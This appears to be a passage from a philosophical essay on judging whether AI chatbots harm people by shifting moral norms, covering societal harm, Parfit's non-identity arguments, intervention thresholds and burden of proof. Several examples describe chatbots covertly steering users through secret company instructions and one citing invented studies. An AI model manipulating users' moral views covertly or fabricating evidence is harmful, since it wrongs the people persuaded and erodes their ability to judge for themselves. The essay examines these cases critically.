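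Even if Devlin was right, his argument doesn't help much against a shift that is complete. A country that has come to accept nepotism still has a shared morality, and if everyone asks the same few chatbots, its people may agree more than they used to. Devlin would then have reason to protect the new norm against reformers. His argument works best during the change, when half a firm calls a promotion corrupt and the other half calls it loyal, and neither trusts the other. (Someone who wants to keep the old norm because it is valuable in itself, as Cohen might have, needs a different argument.)

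In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), Feinberg accepted that some things are evils even though nobody has a grievance about them. Examples might be a cruel thought that the thinker never acts on, or the disappearance of a way of life that its last followers gladly gave up. He thought such evils were real but almost never serious enough to justify punishing anyone. A prisoner deserves to be told whom he injured, and in these cases he injured nobody. But a person who judges a norm shift usually doesn't want to imprison anybody, so she can accept Feinberg's argument and still call the loss regrettable or ask a company to do something about it.

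More recently, the lawyer Smuha (2021) tried to describe harm to a community in *Beyond the individual*, which distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm from AI. Its example is a face recognition system that works badly for people of colour. The system causes individual harm when it leads to discrimination against a particular person. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to everyone in that position. The system also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

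Smuha thinks the law relies too much on individuals to bring cases, and her reasons apply well to norm shifts. One is the knowledge gap problem. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, as Mei doesn't know about the chatbot's secret instructions, and even if they did, they would struggle to prove what it caused. The threshold problem is that a loss may be too small to be worth a lawsuit. An outsider won't hire a lawyer over a drop in her chance of a job from 5% to 4.5%. The egocentrism problem is that people give up their protection for some personal gain, although others are harmed too. A manager may accept a chatbot's terms because it saves him an hour a day, but the applicants he later turns away never agreed to those terms.

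She therefore looks to environmental law, where people can often act against pollution without showing that it made them ill. For AI, she proposes public assessments of a system's likely effects on society, an independent body to monitor the actual effects, and a right for any member of the public to challenge a government decision made without proper assessment or consultation.

An obvious objection is that societal harm is only individual harm to a larger number of people. Smuha's wording is open to this objection, since she says that individuals share the interest in living in an equal society. If each of ten million people has that interest, then a setback to it is ten million small setbacks. She could reply that nobody can enjoy an equal society alone, but a benefit that depends on other people can still belong to each person individually, as the pleasure of singing a duet belongs to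 each singer.

The objection seems right about why societal harm matters, but most of Smuha's practical argument still holds. If ten million people each lose something worth £1 to them and going to court costs £1,000, none of them will sue, even though the total loss is £10 million. A public body could act for them all, whether we describe the loss as society's or as theirs.

The objection is less convincing for people who don't yet exist. If Ana's whole generation owes its existence to the chatbots, the shift left none of its members worse off, so there are no individual losses to add up. But the country and its courts would have existed either way, and we can sensibly say that they have become worse at protecting fair treatment. If that decline matters only because of how people's lives go, we are again comparing different people. If it matters apart from anyone's life, we are claiming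 that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone.

### Objecting without a victim

"Victim" can mean someone who lost something or someone whom others treated unjustly, so sceptics who say that there is nothing to complain about without a victim may be overlooking the second kind. If a neighbour reads your diary, puts it back and never tells anyone, you may be no worse off, but you would still have every right to be angry if you found out. The job seeker whom company A rejected could claim the same right, and so could Mei, even if dropping the complaint helped her career.

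Such wrongs are sometimes trivial, as the sceptic might answer. But a company that is free to wrong people as long as they happen to come out unharmed will eventually harm some of them, because it usually can't know in advance who has another job offer. The larger weakness of this kind of objection is that it applies only when the wrongdoer owed someone something. It therefore works well against covert persuasion, but not against a worse norm that people adopted after fair and open argument, unless the norm leads them to mistreat others.

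The other objection is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Parfit defended the No-Difference View, which holds that if an act greatly lowers the quality of life of future people, its effects are just as bad, and the act is just as wrong, whether or not those same people would have existed otherwise. Suppose that a million people will be born in a country under either norm, but they would be different people under each. Their lives would average 8 out of 10 under the old norm and 6 under the new one. Nobody is worse off under the new norm, but on Parfit's view we have as much reason to prefer the old norm as we would if the same million people were born either way.

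A sceptic who insists that what is bad must be bad for someone has to say that neither of these futures is better than the other. She would have to say the same if the new norm brought the average down to 2, provided those lives were still worth living. David Boonin accepts conclusions of this kind. He suggests that they seem wrong to us because low well-being nearly always means that someone has become worse off, and we easily forget that here it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that many people understand this distinction and still think the community that used up its resources did wrong.

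Judging outcomes impersonally also has a problem. The simplest version adds up everyone's well-being, which implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It arises because that version counts extra people as a gain, so it doesn't arise when comparing populations of the same size. A critic of a norm shift can usually rely on a weaker principle, that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if they live less well. The critic would need a further principle if chatbots also changed how many children people have.

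The sceptic is right that a complaint needs someone to make it, and that nobody in the future with the lower average can demand compensation for having been born into it. But people choosing between the two norms today can have a reason to prefer one even if nobody could later complain about the other. They do need to say how the outcome would be worse, for example that lives would be shorter and lonelier. Calling it "a coarser age" may express only a dislike of change.

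A better norm produces the opposite situation, with identifiable losers and a larger number of people who gain. Suppose that as condemnation of care homes softens, 1,000 daughters keep jobs they would have given up, and 50 parents move into care homes when they would have preferred to live with their families. Whether the daughters' gains justify the parents' losses depends on each parent's complaint. A father who wanted his daughter to give up her career for him has lost something, but he had no claim to it, and her freedom justifies his loss. The daughters' gains don't justify the loss to a widow who gave her son her savings in return for a promised place in his home, because he still owes her either the home or the money.

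*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) presents Parfit's argument that small gains can outweigh a large loss if enough people receive them. Suppose we can give one person an extra year of life or give everyone else one extra minute each. A community of a million people faces this choice once for each member. If it always picks the year, because a year seems far more important, everyone gains one year. If it always picks the minutes, everyone gains about a million minutes, or nearly two years. Ignoring the small benefits would therefore leave each member with almost a year less of life.

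The argument depends on everyone taking a turn at being the person who could have had the year, which doesn't always happen when norms change. A dialect speaker may lose out when recruiters start to expect polished letters, again when schools do, and again when her landlord does. She can accept Parfit's arithmetic and still point out that the small gains keep going to other people.

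## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

The previous steps give seven findings about a shift in norms: what caused it, whether it could be drift, how it compares with a baseline, how good the new norm is, how people came to adopt it, whether they can still correct it, and who lost by it. These findings often disagree. For example, if parents stop hitting their children because a chatbot cited studies it had invented, the new norm is better, but false evidence persuaded them to adopt it.

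A useful verdict gives each finding separately, along with how certain it is, because averaging the findings can hide differences that affect what to do. If the norm scores 9 out of 10 and the route scores 1, the average is 5, the same as for a shift that is middling in both respects. But the parents' case requires correcting the falsehoods and keeping the norm, while the middling shift may require no action.

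Averaging also misleads when the findings are probabilities. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that AI caused a shift, 70% sure that the new norm is worse if it did, and 60% sure that people have lost something if both are true. The average is 70%. But the charge of harm requires all three to be true, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, so the charge is probably false even though each part of it is probably true.

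### What can defeat a charge of harm

The claim that AI harmed people by changing a norm fails if AI didn't contribute to the change. It can still hold if the norm would have changed anyway, because a rival's chatbot might have caused the same change. The claim also fails if nobody lost anything they had a stake in, or if people would have lost just as much under the baseline that suits the question. For example, if a regulator is considering banning only one of several similar chatbots, the baseline is a world where the others remain, and people might lose just as much there.

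Other complaints can still be valid, for example that a company wronged its customers by secretly steering them, or that people will live worse lives in the future.

The remaining findings can weaken the charge but not dismiss it. If drift could explain the shift, it is harder to show that AI pushed people in one direction, but a cruel nickname hurts children however it spread. If the new norm is better, it is less likely that people lost overall, but the widow who gave her son her savings has still lost her place in his home. If the norm changed by a fair route, the developer didn't manipulate anyone, but outsiders may still lose jobs under it. If people can correct the norm, the harm may be short, but it still happened.

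Unfavorable test results have the same limits. Spreading a norm through manipulation doesn't make the norm itself worse, and a norm that nobody can dislodge may be a good one.

### Three cases

The first case in the table is real. The second is a hypothetical in which a company does to its customers what the Hong Kong researchers' chatbot did to volunteers. The third is invented.

| | "Meticulous" spreads in conversation | Customers judge favouritism more mildly | Concern for animals grows and moral vocabulary narrows |
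|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Very probably AI | Probably AI, at least straight after the chat | AI brought the change forward ten years |
| Drift | Unlikely | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Baseline | Words that chatbots neither favour nor avoid | Similar chats without persuasion | The earlier trend |
| Quality | Neither better nor worse | Worse if it affects promotions | Better for animals |
| Route | Unnoticed, but few would object | Secret instructions | Open argument |
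| Correctable? | Yes | Unknown after two weeks | Doubtful |
| Who lost? | Nobody so far | Customers wronged, applicants at risk | Nobody yet |
| **Verdict** | Neutral | A wrong, with harm not shown | Progress, with a risk |
| **Turns on** | Who lost | Route | Whether people can correct it |
| **Would reverse it** | Speakers lose jobs or marks for sounding like a chatbot | Customers knew about the instructions and accepted them | People can't make others understand an objection that isn't about suffering |

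The evidence that AI caused the shift is strongest for "meticulous", the case where it matters least. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, most of the few people who noticed the chatbot's unusual vocabulary put it down to regional or stylistic variation. They would probably have been just as relaxed about picking up a word from a visitor. But the researchers warn that words known as signs of AI may come to suggest low skill or uncritical use of chatbots. This could hurt non-native speakers most, since many rely on chatbots for help with formal English. The harm would then come from a second norm, that people shouldn't sound like a chatbot, and the remedy would be to get recruiters and teachers to read less into a word.

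In the favouritism case, the company wrongs its customers whether or not milder judgements are better. That verdict would change if the customers had signed up for an app that openly promised to make them less judgemental. Whether job applicants are harmed is a separate question. The volunteers' ratings softened, but they didn't want significantly less punishment, and nobody measured promotions. If firms whose staff used the chatbot began to promote more relatives than similar firms did, that would be good evidence of harm. A company that pushed its customers towards strictness might harm different people. When Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for stricter standards, participants wanted more punishment two weeks later, though this result comes from only 26 people and barely reached significance.

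The animal case has to be hypothetical because current models are unlikely to cause such a change. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that models often accepted or elaborated on statements about using pigs, cows and chickens, but almost always refused to do so for cats, dogs and dolphins. When choosing between saving one human and saving many animals, the models favoured the human more strongly than people did.

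Suppose, though, that later chatbots argue openly against keeping hens in cages, and a country bans cages in 2040 when the earlier trend pointed to 2050. Suppose also that people who used to call the cages cruel, degrading or disrespectful now say only that they "cause suffering", as the chatbots do. AI then deserves credit for only ten years of better treatment, but the loss of the other words could be permanent.

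The narrower vocabulary might not be a loss. Someone who thinks only suffering matters would say that people had dropped some confused words and kept the accurate one. To test whether something was lost, researchers could describe a farm whose hens were bred to feel no distress in cages, ask people what, if anything, is wrong with it, and see whether heavy chatbot users have more trouble explaining or understanding an objection. If they do, people may be unable to correct the next moral mistake, and the verdict of progress is in doubt.

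### When to intervene

A regulator or developer may have to act before anyone knows whether a shift is harmful. Let p be the chance that it is, H the cost of letting the harm stand, and B the cost of blocking an improvement. Then intervene when

pH > (1 − p)B

If p is 0.3, H is 10 and B is 3, the expected loss from letting the shift stand is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the expected loss from blocking it is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so the formula favours blocking it. If half the harm could later be undone, the expected loss from letting the shift stand falls to 1.5, and the formula favours leaving it alone.

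The same condition can be written as

p > B / (H + B)

In the original example, intervening is the better choice if the chance of harm is above 3/13, or 23%. If half the harm is reversible, that threshold rises to 3/8, or 37.5%, so a 30% chance of harm no longer justifies intervening. Interventions can be reversible as well. If half the loss from wrongly blocking an improvement could also be recovered, the expected loss from intervening would fall to 1.05, and intervening would again be the better choice.

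Many shifts are neither harmful nor an improvement, but the formula includes only those two outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of harm, a 30% chance of improvement and a 40% chance that the shift makes no difference to anyone. The expected loss from blocking it is then only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which favours intervening even if half the harm is reversible. The formula also leaves out partial interventions. For example, making a company disclose its secret instructions might prevent most of the harm and block very little that is good.

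Some considerations don't fit into H or B. Van de Poel argues in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) that it also matters whether people agreed to a risk, how the risks and benefits are shared, whether anyone can repair the damage, and whether the risk gives one party arbitrary power over another. In the favouritism case, applicants bear H but never agreed to the chatbot's terms.

His main target is a more elaborate method, which weights each moral theory's score for an option by how likely the theory is to be right. He imagines a government choosing a lockdown policy in a pandemic. It gives a 50% chance to a theory that puts the most vulnerable first, 30% to utilitarianism and 20% to libertarianism. With these same beliefs, the government would choose a different policy under each of three rules. Using his invented scores, the weighted sum favours a full lockdown. A rule that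 uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options favours a partial lockdown, and picking the option whose lowest score is highest favours no lockdown.

Van de Poel also objects that citizens who ask why they must stay at home deserve a better reason than "this option had the highest score." A defender might answer that people accept election results without a reason for each vote. Van de Poel replies that elections have democratic legitimacy, while this method starts from one decision-maker's beliefs.

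The simpler formula has the same weakness. If the company sets the numbers, it will probably choose a low H and a high B, and the applicants' representatives would do the opposite. It would help to publish the numbers, let both groups challenge them, and say how much the numbers could change before the decision did. With p at 0.3 and H at 10, for instance, intervening remains the better choice until B passes about 4.3.

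### Inquiry as a response

The best response is often to find out more. Suppose the harm in the example builds up evenly over ten years, at 1 unit a year from a harmful shift and 0.3 from a blocked improvement. A one-year study would then settle whether the shift is harmful.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never intervene | 3 |
| Intervene for good | 2.1 |
| Study for a year, leaving the shift alone meanwhile | 0.3 |
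| Study for a year, blocking the shift meanwhile | 0.21 |

Whether to do the study matters much more here than whether to block the shift in the meantime. This changes if the norm could become locked in within the year, because the study might then come too late to prevent the rest of the harm. The table also leaves out the study's cost and the chance that its results are unclear.

Studies of promotions or hens can't settle a moral question alone. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) describe moral uncertainty as not knowing which values apply to a new situation, or how to apply them. They call the response moral inquiry, in which a community looks for new values and concepts and could still come to agree, unlike in a dispute between people with fixed positions.

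One of their examples is how the concept of brain death developed. Mechanical ventilators came into use in the early 1950s. In 1955, the neurologist C. Miller Fisher described comatose patients for whom "we had no language". Anaesthetists turned to Pope Pius XII in 1957, and he answered that defining death was a matter for doctors. One American newspaper took his statement to mean that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another took it to mean that they could withdraw artificial support. Experts at a 1966 symposium couldn't agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing it just to make transplants easier. The Harvard committee brought these lines of inquiry together in 1968.

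A firm verdict in 1955 would probably have been a bad one, because people would have been asking whether doctors could let a living patient die when nobody was sure that these patients were alive. Critics still say that the committee cared too much about obtaining organs and thought too little about what death is, but its inquiry gave doctors and families criteria they could use.

It also took more than ten years, and people had to make decisions in the meantime. Nickel (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, considers whether moral uncertainty is itself harmful. People who don't know their obligations can't be sure of acting rightly or hold others to account. One objection is that uncertainty can't be harmful when it leads to a better norm or comes from careful thinking. Nickel imagines a family in 1975 deciding whether to take a teenager off life support after a motorcycle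 accident. Being forced to make that decision harms them even if they deliberate admirably, just as pushing someone into deadly danger harms them even if they respond with courage. Nickel doesn't choose between the two views, but both give reasons to limit the uncertainty. For example, a firm could keep its promotion rules while its staff debate whether they are too strict.

Inquiry also has to start, and Nickel and colleagues suggest that social media may bypass it by dividing people into groups that argue with each other but share no discussion. Chatbots might bypass it less visibly. Someone unsure about a care home might once have asked three friends, found that they disagreed and started an argument. If a chatbot immediately gives her a confident answer, that argument never happens. A lack of public doubt about a new norm is therefore poor evidence that people have settled the question.

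### Who has to prove what

Sometimes the evidence isn't enough to decide whether to intervene. If the threshold for intervening is 23% and we can only say that p is between 10% and 50%, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

One view places the burden of proof on whoever causes the change. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, argues that societies are too complex for anyone to predict the effects of changing them, and that people tend to undervalue what they already have. Innovators should therefore have to justify their changes and make them in small steps, reversible where possible, evaluating the results rigorously before each new step. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott, quoted in Pollack's *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd*, similarly argued that innovation brings "certain loss and possible gain".

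This view is weakest where the existing norm is bad. O'Hara accepts that changing a terrible situation, such as Syria's in 2016, risks less, but he still puts the burden of proof on the innovator. Children whose parents hit them could fairly ask why the burden shouldn't be on those who want the hitting to continue.

The opposing view puts the burden of proof on whoever would stop a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) quotes Mill's view that it lies "with those who are against liberty", and lists Feinberg and John Rawls among the philosophers who agree. The home pregnancy test shows what this view protects. Nickel and colleagues recount that in 1976 a practitioner wrote to a public health journal calling for legislation to limit such "potentially dangerous" kits. The worry had some basis, because the early kits were complicated. But the tests gave women privacy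 and more control over what to do next. Women might have waited much longer for these benefits if the makers had first had to prove that nothing would go wrong.

AI policy debates include a similar dispute over the precautionary principle. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, traces the principle to the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that, where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), which argues against the principle, describes it as holding back innovations until their creators prove that they will cause no theoretical harm. The Rio wording allows action before harm is certain, while this stronger version blocks innovation until harm is ruled out. Hardly any norm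 change, even a good one, could meet the stronger standard.

It seems reasonable to divide the burden of proof for AI-driven shifts. Mill's presumption protects people who choose to discuss nepotism with a chatbot and change their minds, so anyone who wants to stop them should have to show harm to others. It gives much less protection to a developer who gives the chatbot secret instructions, because that developer is interfering with other people's choices. The developer should have to justify the change, especially if users have few alternatives or the norm would be hard to reverse.

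The burden of proof can also shift over time. After 20 years under a new norm, people have made plans around it, so a company that wants to retrain its chatbots to bring back the old one is now proposing the change and has to justify it.

### Common mistakes and their signs

- People credit AI with everything that changed after a certain date. They have figures for before and after, but no estimate of what would have happened without AI.
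- Researchers treat a change in wording as a change in morals. All their evidence is text, and they haven't checked what people do or object to.
- Critics and defenders choose the baseline that suits them. They use a different one for shifts they like.
- Someone excuses a method because it led to a good norm. They would condemn the same method if it had pushed people the other way.
- A company takes its users' approval as proof that a shift was good. It asked them only after the chatbot had changed their views.
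- A critic says that "society" was harmed and stops there. Asked who lost what, the critic can't name a group or a loss.
- An official reports "no evidence of harm" as if it meant "no harm". Nobody has done a study that could have found any.
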